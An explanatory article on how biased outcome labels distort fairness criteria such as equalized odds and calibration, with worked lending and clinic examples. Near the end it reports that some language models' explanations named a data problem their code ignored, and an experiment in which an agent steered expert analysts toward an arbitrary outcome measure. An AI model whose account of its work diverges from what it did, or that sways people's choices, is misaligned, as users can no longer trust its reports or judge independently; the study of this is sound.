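# Biased labels and the limits of fairness criteria computed on recorded outcomes

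## Fairness criteria and the outcome they are computed on

Algorithmic fairness is the study, within computer science and statistics, of whether models that make predictions about people treat social groups, such as races or sexes, acceptably. Banks use such models to grant loans, courts to judge defendants and hospitals to pick patients for extra care. Researchers mostly judge the models by fairness criteria, which are numerical tests that compare some rate, often an error rate, between groups. Counting errors requires a correct answer for each person, which researchers nearly always take from existing records such as loan files, arrest registers or medical bills. Label bias is error in these records that differs systematically between groups. It can allow a model that treats groups unequally to pass a fairness test, or cause one that treats them equally to fail.

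Most of these models are classifiers, which learn from labelled examples to sort people into two classes. A bank that wants to predict repayment starts with its past borrowers. Each has some features X (income, debts, years in the same job) and a label, which is 1 if the file shows repayment and 0 if it shows default. A learning algorithm searches for a function of the features whose output is as close as possible to the labels, for instance by minimising the sum of the squared differences. With unlimited data, the best such function would give, for any set of features, the share of people with those features whose label is 1. The learned function's output is the risk score S. The bank then picks a threshold to turn the score into a yes-or-no prediction Ŷ. Applicants who score above the threshold have Ŷ = 1 and get the loan.

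A denotes the group a person belongs to. Y* is the true outcome the bank wants to predict, which here is whether the applicant would repay. Y is the recorded label, 1 or 0, that the algorithm trains on.

### A lending example

A hypothetical bank has 1,000 applicants from group a and 1,000 from group b. It lends to all of them as an experiment, so it learns everyone's outcome. Assume for now that its records contain no mistakes, so Y equals Y*. The bank's score takes only two values, 0.8 and 0.3, and the rule it is considering would approve everyone who scores 0.8.

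| | Group a, repaid | Group a, defaulted | Group b, repaid | Group b, defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve (S = 0.8) | 480 | 120 | 160 | 40 |
| Refuse (S = 0.3) | 120 | 280 | 240 | 560 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 400 | 600 |

The base rate, the share of a group whose outcome is positive, is 60% in group a and 40% in group b. The true positive rate, the share of repayers whom the rule approves, is 80% in group a (480 of 600) and 40% in group b (160 of 400). The false positive rate, the share of defaulters whom the rule approves, is 30% in group a and about 7% in group b. The selection rate, the share of all applicants who get a loan, is 60% in group a and 20% in group b.

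Calibration is computed along the rows of the table rather than down the columns. Of the people who score 0.8, 80% repay in both group a (480 of 600) and group b (160 of 200). Of those who score 0.3, 30% repay in both groups. The score therefore matches the probability of repayment exactly in each group, but a person from group b who would repay is half as likely to get a loan as a person from group a who would repay.

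### Four criteria

Researchers have proposed dozens of fairness criteria. In the textbook chapter *Classification*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan sort them into three families called independence, separation and sufficiency. Most of what follows uses four criteria. In the formulas, P is a share of people, and the vertical bar means "among those with".

Demographic parity, the main form of independence, requires equal selection rates:

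P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

Outcomes play no part in it. The bank fails, with 60% against 20%.

Calibration by group requires that people with the same score have the outcome equally often in every group, and as often as the score indicates:

P(Y* = 1 | S = s, A = a) = P(Y* = 1 | S = s, A = b) = s, for every score s

The bank's scores are calibrated for each group. Sufficiency is the same condition without the final "= s", and scores that satisfy it can be relabelled to make them calibrated. According to *Classification*, ordinary training with no fairness constraint tends to produce calibrated scores for each group, as long as the model can predict group membership from the features.

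Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y* = 1, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y* = 1, A = b)

Equalized odds, or separation, adds equal false positive rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y* = y, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y* = y, A = b), for y = 1 and for y = 0

The bank fails both. Its true positive rates are 80% and 40%, and its false positive rates differ as well.

### The case for equalized odds

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposed equalized odds to address two flaws in demographic parity. First, a bank can satisfy demographic parity while selecting carefully in only one group, for example by approving the 200 best applicants from group a and 200 random ones from group b. Second, when base rates differ, demographic parity rules out even a perfect predictor. A bank that correctly predicted every repayment might approve 600 people from group a and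 400 from group b, which would violate demographic parity. The same bank would satisfy equalized odds, because its true positive rate would be 100% and its false positive rate zero in both groups.

Approval rates may therefore differ between groups under equalized odds, but only as far as the outcomes differ. The moral idea in *Classification* is that the outcome divides the population into "strata of equal claim to acceptance", so everyone who would repay has the same claim to a loan. If one group has more people who would repay, the lender may approve more of its members.

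Hardt and colleagues also argued that equalized odds gives lenders an incentive to collect better data. A lender that only maximises profit has little reason to learn to tell good risks from bad in a small group, and the good risks in that group go without loans. Equalized odds shifts the cost of this ignorance to the lender, because the lender cannot classify any group more accurately than the group it understands worst. Better data would let the lender recover the lost profit. Hardt and colleagues estimated the cost on a sample of 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. With one threshold for all races, a lender would earn 99.3% of the maximum profit. It would earn 92.8% under equal opportunity, 80.2% under equalized odds and 69.8% under demographic parity.

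In *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact*, Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2016) arrived at an equivalent criterion at about the same time and called its violation "disparate mistreatment".

The usual objection to requiring equal error rates is that the most accurate predictor generally has unequal error rates when base rates differ, so equalizing them makes predictions for some group less accurate than they could be. Defenders reply that what matters is who is harmed by the mistakes, and that the groups with higher error rates are often the ones that were treated badly in the past. Both sides assume that the errors have been counted correctly.

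### Why the criteria conflict

The invented bank could not have passed every test by building a better score. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) considered scores that are calibrated in each group and have the same average for repayers in both groups and the same average for defaulters in both groups. They proved that such scores exist only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. Calibration forces the average score in a group to equal its base rate p, so if repayers average u and defaulters average v, then p·u + (1 − p)·v = p. A second group with a different base rate gives a second line in u and v, and the two lines cross only at u = 1 and v = 0, which is perfect prediction.

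Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived the matching result for yes-or-no predictions from an identity:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × true positive rate

The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of approved applicants who repay. If two groups have the same PPV but different values of p, the two error rates cannot both be equal across the groups unless the rule approves no repayers or no defaulters.

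Suppose the bank insists on equalized odds anyway. With this score, its best option is to approve a randomly chosen 10 of every 17 high scorers in group a, and all high scorers plus a randomly chosen 2 of every 17 low scorers in group b. The true positive rate is then 47% and the false positive rate 18% in both groups. But 80% of the approved applicants in group a repay, compared with only 64% in group b. The public dispute over COMPAS, a risk score for criminal defendants in the United States, was about the same conflict.

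### What "observational" means

All four criteria depend only on how often each combination of group, prediction and outcome occurs. Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, call such criteria "observational", a term that also covers criteria that use the features. Hardt and colleagues use "oblivious" for a slightly narrower notion. This is convenient for an auditor, who can check the criteria without examining the model or guessing at anyone's motives. In the bank's case, the eight counts in the table are enough to check all four.

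It also limits what an audit can find out, as Hardt and colleagues showed with two imaginary situations. In the first, group membership and repayment are correlated for some reason, and the lender has two features. One, such as the language an applicant speaks at home, only indicates group membership. The other, such as past financial activity, reflects repayment itself. The most accurate score adds the two together, so applicants with identical financial histories get different scores because of their language. In the second situation, the only feature is wealth. Richer people repay more often, the groups differ in wealth, and group membership adds no information about repayment once the lender knows an applicant's wealth. The most accurate score is then wealth itself. Only the first score appears to profile applicants by group.

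Hardt and colleagues then chose the numbers so that the two situations produce identical data. They coded group and outcome as +1 or −1, with a repayment rate of about 88% in one group and 12% in the other. In the first situation, the informative feature is the outcome plus random noise, and the score is that feature plus the group marker. In the second, they gave wealth the same distribution within each group as the first situation's score, and made the chance of repayment at each level of wealth, 1/(1 + e^(−2 × wealth)), the same as at an equal score in the first. Each combination of group, score and outcome is therefore as common in one situation as in the other. Any observational test must give the same result for both scores, and neither satisfies equalized odds.

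Kilbertus and colleagues argue that whether a score discriminates depends on the causal path from group to score, and on whether that path runs through a variable one accepts as legitimate. They prove that no observational criterion can determine this in general. Determining it requires assumptions about how the data came about.

How outcomes are recorded is also part of how the data came about. The bank's eight counts could come from accurate files, or equally from files in which a collections office had wrongly marked 200 of group b's repayers as defaulters. In the second case, both groups actually repay 60% of the time, and the difference in recorded base rates that caused the conflict between the criteria results from the office's errors.

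### The premise about the outcome

The argument for equalized odds concerns the true outcome, Y*, but audits compute fairness criteria on the recorded outcome, Y, because that is what the data contain. A person has a claim to a loan because she would repay it, and a 1 in the file matters only as evidence that she would. The defence of the perfect predictor also depends on Y*, since it is hard to call a model discriminatory when it correctly predicts what each person will do. That defence does not cover a model that predicts every entry in a faulty file, even though the model would score perfectly in an audit against that file.

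The researchers who proposed the criteria knew that recorded outcomes may differ from true ones. Zafar and colleagues recommended their criterion for settings where the ground truth about past decisions is available, and thought parity of outcomes more suitable where past decisions cannot be trusted. Chouldechova acknowledged that the true outcome in her setting is reoffending, "which is not what we observe". Hardt and colleagues defined their criterion on the "true outcome", but warned that its measurement "might in itself be unreliable or biased" and that passing the test proves nothing conclusively. Their own credit data are an example, since they counted a person as a defaulter after a payment at least 90 days late on any account. At a common cutoff for prime-rate loans, 18% of people default in that sense, but the chance of default on an individual new loan is around 2%, which is closer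 to what a lender deciding on that loan cares about.

Everyday practice is less cautious. Fairlearn, a software library for fairness audits, computes equalized odds from an input named "y_true", which its documentation describes as "Ground truth (correct) labels". The library treats whatever column the user supplies as correct. In medicine, Gadhoumi, Senior and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare*, reviewed 35 studies from before December 2022 that tried to reduce bias in clinical algorithms, and found that all of them measured their success with group fairness metrics. Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2026), in *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*, catalogued 63 fairness metrics and found that 48 depend on outcome labels. They consider those 48 justified if one accepts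 that the labels fairly represent the population, but prefer metrics that ignore the labels where these may encode unequal access to care.

Researchers can measure how far the two computations diverge by keeping a clean set of labels alongside a corrupted one. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) does this for models that outline objects in pictures, scoring them by how well their outlines overlap with the labelled ones. On a dataset of celebrity faces, raising label corruption from 50% to 75% narrowed the accuracy gap between groups from 11.4% to 10.0% when measured against the corrupted labels, but widened it from 5.5% to 17.0% when measured against the clean ones.

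## The outcome that is meant and the outcome that is recorded

Researchers who corrupt labels on purpose still have the clean ones to compare them with. A bank, hospital or employer usually has only the recorded label Y, and has to use other evidence to judge how far Y departs from the true outcome Y*. The two can differ because people disagree about what the true outcome is, because nobody observed it, or because somebody observed it and got it wrong.

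### Contested, unobserved and misrecorded outcomes

Suppose an insurer wants a model that picks good employees from job applications. One director uses "good" to mean people who sell many policies, while another uses it to mean people who train their colleagues and stay for years. No amount of observing employees would settle the matter, because the directors disagree about what the firm should value, and there is no true outcome to record until they agree.

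Their choice can also favour one group over another. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of a company that counts employees as good if they are rarely late. Poorer people are late more often because of traffic jams and problems with public transport. If people with an immigrant background are poorer on average and live further from work, this label puts them at a disadvantage, even when they outperform their colleagues in other ways. Whether the label is biased depends on the definition, though, because it is accurate for an employer who cares only about punctuality.

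An undetected burglary poses a different problem. The law defines burglary clearly enough for people to agree about most cases, and a given person either committed one or did not, but if nobody caught the burglar, no record shows who did it. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) distinguishes outcomes that are fundamentally unobservable, such as true criminal behaviour, from outcomes that only practical barriers prevent people from measuring, such as each patient's detailed health needs. More funding would pay for the health assessments, but it would not identify everyone who committed a burglary.

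Welfare fraud is even harder to record, because it depends on what the claimant intended. The British Department for Work and Pensions labelled claims by whether they contained an inaccuracy, which covers honest mistakes as well as fraud. Coston (2026) recounts in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* that independent investigations later found the department's algorithm made systematically more errors for some groups, with differences by age and disability. A label like this is biased against any group whose members find the forms harder to fill in.

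In a missed diagnosis, a doctor examines a patient who has the disease and records her as healthy. She is a hidden positive, a person whose true outcome is positive but whose recorded label is negative. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, point out that doctors more often misdiagnose or overlook a condition in women when self-reported pain is one of its symptoms. A model trained on diagnoses of such a condition would underestimate how many women have it.

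A better blood test would reduce missed diagnoses, but it would not help the insurer's directors. Many real labels need more than one remedy. For a label such as neglect, people disagree about when a poor, crowded home becomes a neglectful one, officials never see most neglect, and investigators make mistakes about the families they visit. "Toxic speech" is easier to observe because the comment is there to read, but people disagree just as much about what counts as toxic.

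### Construct validity

Psychologists have had a vocabulary for such problems since the 1950s. Jacobs and Wallach (2021), in *Measurement and Fairness*, urged computer scientists to adopt it. A construct is an abstract quantity that nobody can observe directly, such as teaching ability or job quality. An operationalization is the rule that turns the construct into data. Construct validity is how well the resulting data measure the construct.

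Even height needs a rule, because someone has to decide whether shoes and hair count. Suppose that a person's true height is h and that the n-th reading with a ruler is

ĥₙ = h + εₙ

where the errors εₙ average zero. The mean of many readings then approaches h. Jacobs and Wallach contrast this with the heights that people give on dating websites. Men and women both exaggerate, but men do so more often and by more. These errors do not average zero, and they differ by gender, so collecting more profiles does not remove them.

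Suppose the insurer uses performance reviews to measure job quality, a less clearly defined construct. Managers score each employee from 1 to 5, and the firm records Y = 1 for an average of 4 or more. Jacobs and Wallach describe one test of reliability and seven aspects of validity, and each suggests a possible problem with the reviews as a measure.

| Test | What should hold | What would count against the reviews |
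|---|---|---|
| Test–retest reliability | Repeated measurements agree if the person has not changed | An employee doing the same work gets a 2 in March and a 5 in June |
| Face validity | The results look plausible | The colleague whom everyone asks for help scores near the bottom |
| Content validity | The rule covers what belongs to the construct and nothing else | The form covers sales but not the training of colleagues |
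| Convergent validity | The results agree with measures that have already proved valid | Scores bear no relation to expert grading of work samples |
| Discriminant validity | The results follow other constructs only as far as these are really related | Scores rise with the number of lunches shared with the manager |
| Predictive validity | The results predict related facts that the rule leaves out | Customers of high scorers cancel as often as customers of low scorers |
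| Hypothesis validity | The results support well-founded theories about the construct | Scores do not rise with experience in a job that takes years to learn |
| Consequential validity | Using the measure has acceptable effects | Employees neglect customers and court the manager |

Measures in real use have failed these tests. Many American school districts rate teachers with software that infers a teacher's effect from changes in students' test scores. Jacobs and Wallach cite a New York teacher with more than 26 years of experience who scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, although his teaching can hardly have changed that much. Another teacher got a low score despite excellent reviews from her principal, her colleagues and her students' parents, which is a failure of convergent validity if the reviews can be trusted more than the software.

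Some of the tests can miss label bias. A manager who takes half a point off every woman's score, year after year, produces highly repeatable scores. Checking whether managers agree would be an obvious extra test of the reviews, but two managers can share a prejudice. Jacobs and Wallach leave agreement between raters out of their framework as less relevant to quantitative methods. Tests of convergent validity can miss shared bias too. Jacobs and Wallach warn that COMPAS scores would probably agree with other risk scores that also treat arrests as crimes, and that this agreement would create a false sense of security. Evidence from a different kind of source, such as customer cancellations, is more useful to the insurer, as long as customers do not share the managers' prejudice.

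Discriminant validity, which seems a natural test for bias, needs a standard of comparison. Job quality might really differ somewhat between two groups, so a correlation between scores and group membership proves little by itself. Coston therefore proposes a relative standard for finished models. The analyst names one or more acceptable stand-ins for the true outcome, and one thing the model should not predict, such as race. The analyst then rescales the model's scores to fit each of these separately and compares the prediction errors. The model passes only if there is strong evidence that it predicts the acceptable outcomes better than it predicts race.

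Coston tried this on a law school admissions model, which used admission-test scores and college grades to predict whether a student's first-year grades would be above the median. The acceptable outcomes were first-year grades, overall law school grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed for gender but not for race. Its scores had a correlation of 0.39 with race and 0.22 to 0.29 with the three measures of success. A second model, trained to make race hard to recover from its internal representation of each student, also did not pass, although its scores had a correlation of only 0.10 with race, less than with any measure of success.

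Failing to pass is inconclusive because the sample may be too small, and 93% of the students in these data are white. A biased model can also pass. If managers take half a point off women's scores, a model might still predict the reviews much better than it predicts gender, and so pass despite being biased against women.

### Five sources of error

Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, sort the ways in which a recorded label can mislead a decision maker into five. They call one of them outcome measurement error, and in the insurer's case it is the gap between a person's reviews and the quality of the person's work. The other four arise only where decisions affect outcomes:

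- Intervention effects: the insurer gave some recruits a mentor, and their reviews are better than they would have been without one.
- Selective labels: applicants whom the insurer rejected have no reviews at all.
- Selection bias: past interviewers preferred graduates of certain colleges, so the files hold few reviews of anyone else.
- Confounding: interviewers hired people for a charm that no file records, and charm also raises reviews. The reviews of those hired are then a poor guide to how rejected applicants with similar files would have done.

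When a model estimates something that the decision cannot change, such as the nutritional content of a meal, only measurement error remains.

Guerdan and colleagues also argue that every such system contains two models. The prediction model computes a score from the features. The measurement model is a set of assumptions about how the recorded label Y relates to the true outcome Y*, and developers often leave it unstated. They cannot learn it from past data, because the data do not contain Y*. Guerdan and colleagues list five published methods for combining human and machine decisions that assume Y = Y*.

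Ordinary testing evaluates only the prediction model. Developers set aside some labelled cases, have the model predict the labels, and count the errors. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) treats the test sets used to compare models as measuring instruments. It notes that inferring the expected error on new cases from the error on a test set needs little measurement theory, but both errors are measured against the recorded label. A model that scores 95% on a test set of performance reviews should predict about 95% of new reviews correctly, but this doesn't show that it can predict how well people work.

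The Oracle Test, a thought experiment from research on child welfare, helps to separate the two models. The developer imagines a model that predicts the recorded label perfectly, then lists the worries that remain. With a perfect predictor of reviews, the insurer would know exactly what its managers will think of each applicant. If it would still hesitate to hire based on those predictions, its doubts are about the label, and a more accurate model will not help.

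### What label bias is not

People often blame unfair models on "biased data", a phrase that covers several problems with different remedies. A clerk who accidentally flips one label in ten, no matter whose it is, adds random label noise. According to Suresh and Guttag, a model trained on measurements with purely random errors will, given enough data, converge to the model that correct measurements would have produced. That holds for a quantity like height, where the errors average zero. With yes-or-no labels, the errors change the scores. Applicants who repay 80% of the time appear to repay 74% of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1), and those who repay 30% of the time appear to repay 34%. But the ranking of applicants does not change, and the scores of equally reliable applicants move by the same amount in both groups. If the clerk's only errors are instead to mark repayers in group b as defaulters,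 a model that can infer group membership will rank members of group b below equally reliable members of group a.

Errors in the features are easier to find than errors in the labels. COMPAS takes account of a defendant's earlier arrests and of arrests among friends and family, and these counts partly reflect where the police patrol. If the outcome labels were accurate, an auditor could compare predictions with outcomes and see the errors these features caused. But as Passi and Barocas (2019) observe in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, when the same process has mislabelled both the training data and the test data, nobody can tell from those data when the model is making mistakes.

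Suresh and Guttag describe two imaginary engineers to explain how unrepresentative samples differ from biased labels. One builds a smile detector that misses more smiles on women's faces than on men's. She collects more pictures of women, and the problem shrinks. Her colleague trains a model on human assessors' ratings of job candidates, and it rarely recommends women. He also collects more data on women, but nothing changes, because the new ratings come from the same assessors.

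Group membership may also be recorded wrongly. Jacobs and Wallach note that race and gender are contested constructs too, and recommend that people report their own. Auditors without such reports may guess, for instance from surnames. In the lending example, the bank approved 80% of the repayers in group a and 40% of those in group b. If an auditor puts a random fifth of each group's repayers in the wrong group, the apparent group a contains 480 repayers from a and 80 from b. Its true positive rate is then 74%, and the rate for the apparent group b is 51%. The measured gap shrinks from 40 points to 23, even though every recorded outcome is correct.

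A record can also be correct and still reflect an injustice, which Suresh and Guttag call historical bias. Better measurement does not remove it, as the lending example shows. If a collections office's errors caused the gap in repayment, a careful check of the files would correct them, and group b's repayment rate would rise from 40% to 60%, the same as group a's. Now suppose the files are right, and group b repays less often because employers long kept its members out of well-paid jobs, so they have no savings when they lose work. The bank could check the same 1,000 files and find nothing to correct. A model trained on the checked labels would refuse as many members of group b as before, and the bank would be more confident in the 40% figure. That figure would change only if someone raised the group's incomes or savings. To change who gets loans in the meantime, the bank would have to give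 weight to something other than predicted repayment.

The same column of data can show label bias or historical bias, depending on what the decision maker means to predict. Jacobs (2021), in *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI*, discusses a hiring tool that measures "employee quality" by a person's average salary over the last three years. Even if the payroll records are correct, they are a biased measure of quality, because existing pay gaps by gender and race make some people look worse than they are. If the firm instead wants to predict what salary an applicant will accept, the same records might be quite accurate, and the objection would be that the firm is taking advantage of past unfairness. An auditor cannot tell which objection applies without knowing what the firm wants the model for.

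### How organizations choose what to predict

The target variable is the quantity that a model learns to predict. Passi and Barocas watched one company choose and revise its target. Their account draws on six months of fieldwork in 2017 at a large American e-commerce business, where one of them worked as a data scientist. A subsidiary, which they call CarCorp, collected the details of people with poor credit who wanted a car loan and sold those details to dealers as sales leads. CarCorp wanted to improve the "quality" of the leads so that dealers would keep buying.

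The staff agreed that a good lead for a dealer was someone that dealer would finance. The obvious label was the dealers' own past decisions, but few dealers shared these with CarCorp, and the others had little reason to start. The team turned to credit scores. The law barred CarCorp from fetching exact scores without each person's consent, but the company had bought approximate ranges for about 10% of its leads. According to market research and trade wisdom, a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chances of getting financing, so the team tried to predict whether a person's score was above 500. Many people fell in the range from 476 to 525, and the models separated those above 500 from those below it only slightly better than chance. Free public data did not help. The team could not tell in advance whether commercial data would be worth the price, and did not buy any. The project stopped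 two months later.

Passi and Barocas describe a "chain of proxies" in which credit scores stood in for dealers' decisions, which stood in for the chance of getting finance, which stood in for quality. The choice of target would have affected how borrowers were treated. A model of dealers' decisions would have sent people to the dealer most likely to lend to them, but it would also have copied any prejudice in the dealers' past choices. A credit score cutoff of 500 might have led dealers to consider people they usually overlooked, but people below it might never have reached a dealer. The team never explicitly debated these differences. The choice depended on the available data, the cost of more data and the difficulty of the prediction task. Jacobs argues that such choices are governance decisions, and that organizations mostly make them without noticing.

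*Measurement as Bricolage* (Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 15 data scientists in education and healthcare, recruited through the researchers' own professional networks. Most worked with whatever data already existed. They were flexible about whether a target measured the right thing, but several were strict about accuracy. One would drop a project if the model scored below 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. Another set out to predict complications of diabetes, found heart disease hard to predict, and switched to kidney function, which was closely tied to the measurements already in the data. This data scientist was demonstrating a new method and would have been more careful with a model meant for patients.

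There can be good reasons to accept an imperfect measure of the outcome. A developer of mathematics software in the same study did not want to test pupils more often, because tests take time from lessons. A data scientist working on animal diseases went through 20 to 30 rounds of corrections with vets before accepting a definition. Another data scientist abandoned a model that predicted test results for coeliac disease well, because only patients who already looked ill to a doctor had test results and the clinic wanted to screen everyone. The data scientist noticed this problem by thinking about where the data came from, since it did not show in the accuracy figures.

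Guerdan and colleagues suggest that accuracy is treated more strictly than validity because it can be expressed as a single number, while validity requires several kinds of evidence. This imbalance can favour biased labels. If managers routinely mark down part-time employees, and the files show who works part-time, the prejudice makes reviews easier to predict. A firm that compares possible targets by accuracy may then choose the reviews over a fairer measure.

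*Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) suggests that firms test several candidate targets for bias before choosing one, and check whether each predicts related outcomes. The insurer could train one model on reviews and another on customer cancellations, and see how well each predicts the other's label. This comparison takes little work if the data exist, but it will miss any bias that all the candidates share.

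Language models now make some of these choices. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) asked 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write code for risk prediction in child welfare, healthcare and employment. In each case the goal was to predict what would happen to a person without help, but the data included people who had received help, which may have improved their outcomes. Under the study's assumptions, one acceptable solution was to train only on people who had received no help. When the prompt did not mention the problem, none of the six models tested in August 2026 dealt with it in child welfare or healthcare. Five newer models did so in 23% of their child-welfare answers and 2% of their healthcare answers. In employment, the older models did so in 20% of their answers and the newer ones in 78%.

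In 57% of the newer models' child-welfare answers, the explanation mentioned that past decisions affect outcomes, but the code did not account for this. When the prompt specified the target, the necessary assumption and the procedure, 99–100% of the answers were right. Zhang and Coston chose this problem partly because it has a concrete fix. A poor proxy does not, so the results do not show whether a model would notice that performance reviews are a bad measure of job quality. A firm also cannot count on its analysts to overrule a bad suggestion. Zhang and Coston cite an Anthropic experiment in which the experimenters told an AI agent to favour a randomly chosen outcome measure, and 92% of the expert analysts using the agent chose that measure.

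## How errors in the label change each fairness criterion

Auditors identify a model's mistakes by comparing its predictions with the recorded label. Where the label is wrong, they count a correct prediction as a mistake or a mistake as a correct prediction. The effect on a fairness test depends on the criterion, the direction of the labelling errors, and whether the model has learned to predict those errors.

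### Recorded rates as mixtures

A hypothetical pain clinic uses a screening tool to pick patients for a scan. Y* is 1 if a patient has a certain disease, Y is 1 if a doctor has diagnosed it, and Ŷ is 1 if the tool picks the patient. Within a group, T and F are the tool's true and false positive rates measured against Y*. An auditor wants to know T and F, but her only record of the disease is the diagnoses. She can compute the recorded true positive rate, which is the share of diagnosed patients the tool picks, and the recorded false positive rate, which is the share of undiagnosed patients it picks.

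Each of these two sets of patients may contain both sick and healthy people. Let π be the share of diagnosed patients who are really sick, and ρ the share of undiagnosed patients who are hidden positives. Splitting the diagnosed patients into sick and healthy gives

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A) = π × P(Ŷ = 1 | Y* = 1, Y = 1, A) + (1 − π) × P(Ŷ = 1 | Y* = 0, Y = 1, A)

Now assume that, among people of the same group with the same true outcome, label error is unrelated to the prediction. In the clinic, this means that the tool picks sick women equally often whether or not a doctor has diagnosed them, and likewise for healthy women and for men. The two probabilities on the right are then T and F. The same step for undiagnosed patients gives the second formula:

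recorded true positive rate = πT + (1 − π)F

recorded false positive rate = ρT + (1 − ρ)F

With a perfect record, π is 1, ρ is 0, and the recorded rates equal the true ones. Subtracting the second formula from the first gives (π − ρ)(T − F). Errors in either direction therefore make a useful tool look worse than it is at telling sick people from healthy ones, especially in the group with the worst records.

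### A tool with truly equal odds

Suppose the clinic has 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and 400 of each have the disease. The tool picks 80% of the sick and 20% of the healthy in both groups, so it satisfies equalized odds. The doctors diagnose all the sick men but only half of the sick women, and they never diagnose a healthy person.

| | Diagnosed | Diagnosed and picked | Undiagnosed | Undiagnosed and picked |
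|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 400 | 320 (80%) | 600 | 120 (20%) |
| Women | 200 | 160 (80%) | 800 | 280 (35%) |

The recorded true positive rates are equal, because everyone with a diagnosis is sick (π = 1) and the tool flags diagnosed and undiagnosed sick women equally often. The recorded false positive rates differ. Of the 800 undiagnosed women, 200 are hidden positives, so ρ is 0.25 and the women's recorded rate is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.35. The tool therefore satisfies equal opportunity but not equalized odds. The failure comes from the 160 sick women whom the tool flagged and the doctors missed. The audit counts them as false positives, although they are the patients who gain most from the tool.

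If the clinic insists on passing the audit, it can hardly do so by changing how the tool treats women. Even if the tool stopped picking healthy women altogether, the 160 hidden positives would keep women's recorded false positive rate at 20%. Making the tool worse for men is easier. If it picks 90 more healthy men, their false positive rate rises to 35% and the tool meets equal odds in the audit, but healthy men are now much more likely than healthy women to get a needless scan.

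Any other tool that passes has the same defect. With π = 1 in both groups, passing requires the same T for men and women, and it requires a gap in the true false positive rates of

F (men) − F (women) = ρ × (T − F (women))

where ρ is the women's share of hidden positives. Here that is 0.25 × 0.6, or 15 percentage points. The gap disappears only if T equals F for women, which means that the tool picks sick and healthy women equally often and is useless to them.

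As with the bank's files, the auditor cannot find the errors from the counts alone. The table would be the same if only 200 women were sick, the doctors diagnosed all of them, and the tool really did pick 35% of healthy women. In that case, though, the clinic should fix the tool.

### Perfect predictors and perfect copies

Two more tools show how far an audit can go wrong. One predicts the disease perfectly, and the other picks exactly the patients whom the doctors diagnosed.

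| Tool | Recorded true positive rate, men / women | Recorded false positive rate, men / women | True positive rate, men / women | False positive rate, men / women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tool | 80% / 80% | 20% / 35% | 80% / 80% | 20% / 20% |
| Tool made worse for men | 80% / 80% | 35% / 35% | 80% / 80% | 35% / 20% |
| Perfect predictor | 100% / 100% | 0% / 25% | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% |
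| Copy of the record | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 100% / 50% | 0% / 0% |

A model that perfectly predicts illness fails equalized odds because it flags the 200 sick women whom the doctors missed, who count as false positives because they are recorded as healthy. A model that copies the recorded diagnoses passes every test of error rates but finds only half of the sick women. Hardt and colleagues recommended equalized odds partly because a perfect predictor satisfies it, but when the record is biased, the model that reproduces the bias satisfies it instead.

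In *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019), Blum and Stangl prove a similar result for a model of labelling bias in which some positives in the disadvantaged group are labelled negative. Equalized odds on the biased data rules out the best classifier, because it could lower its recorded false positive rate for that group only by rejecting some true positives. Equal opportunity does not rule it out. If some negatives are also labelled positive, the best classifier can fail to equalize both the recorded true positive rates and the recorded false positive rates. *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms* (2022) describes an experiment in which 40% of the majority's labels are wrong, so the best possible classifier has a recorded true positive rate of 60% for the majority. Its rate for the minority is one minus the share of the minority's labels that are wrong, so the two rates are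 equal only if that share is also 40%.

The mixture formulas do not apply to a model that copies the recorded diagnoses, because it treats diagnosed and undiagnosed sick women differently. A real model can come close to this when its features reveal which patients the doctors overlook. If one doctor misses every case of the disease in women and the files name each patient's doctor, the model will learn to predict that women who see this doctor are healthy. An audit against the same doctor's diagnoses will count those predictions as correct.

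### Equal error rates in the label

Labels can mislead even if the errors are equally common in both groups. Suppose that doctors at another clinic find every case but also wrongly diagnose 10% of healthy men and 10% of healthy women. Half of the men and a fifth of the women are sick, and the tool again has T = 0.8 and F = 0.2 for everyone.

Among 1,000 men, the doctors diagnose 500 sick and 50 healthy people, so π, the share of diagnosed people who are sick, is 500/550, or about 0.91. Among 1,000 women, they diagnose 200 sick and 80 healthy people, so π is 200/280, or about 0.71. The recorded true positive rate is then about 0.75 for men and 0.63 for women. The doctors' errors create this 12-point gap, even though their error rates and the tool's actual true positive rate are the same for both groups.

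The reason is that π and ρ depend on the base rate as well as on the error rates. If a share p of a group is sick, and doctors diagnose a share r of the sick and a share w of the healthy, then

π = pr / (pr + (1 − p)w)

ρ = p(1 − r) / (p(1 − r) + (1 − p)(1 − w))

As the disease becomes more common in a group, mistaken diagnoses make up a smaller share of all diagnoses, and missed cases make up a larger share of the undiagnosed. If the doctors instead missed half of all cases and made no other mistakes, the recorded false positive rates would be 40% for men and 27% for women.

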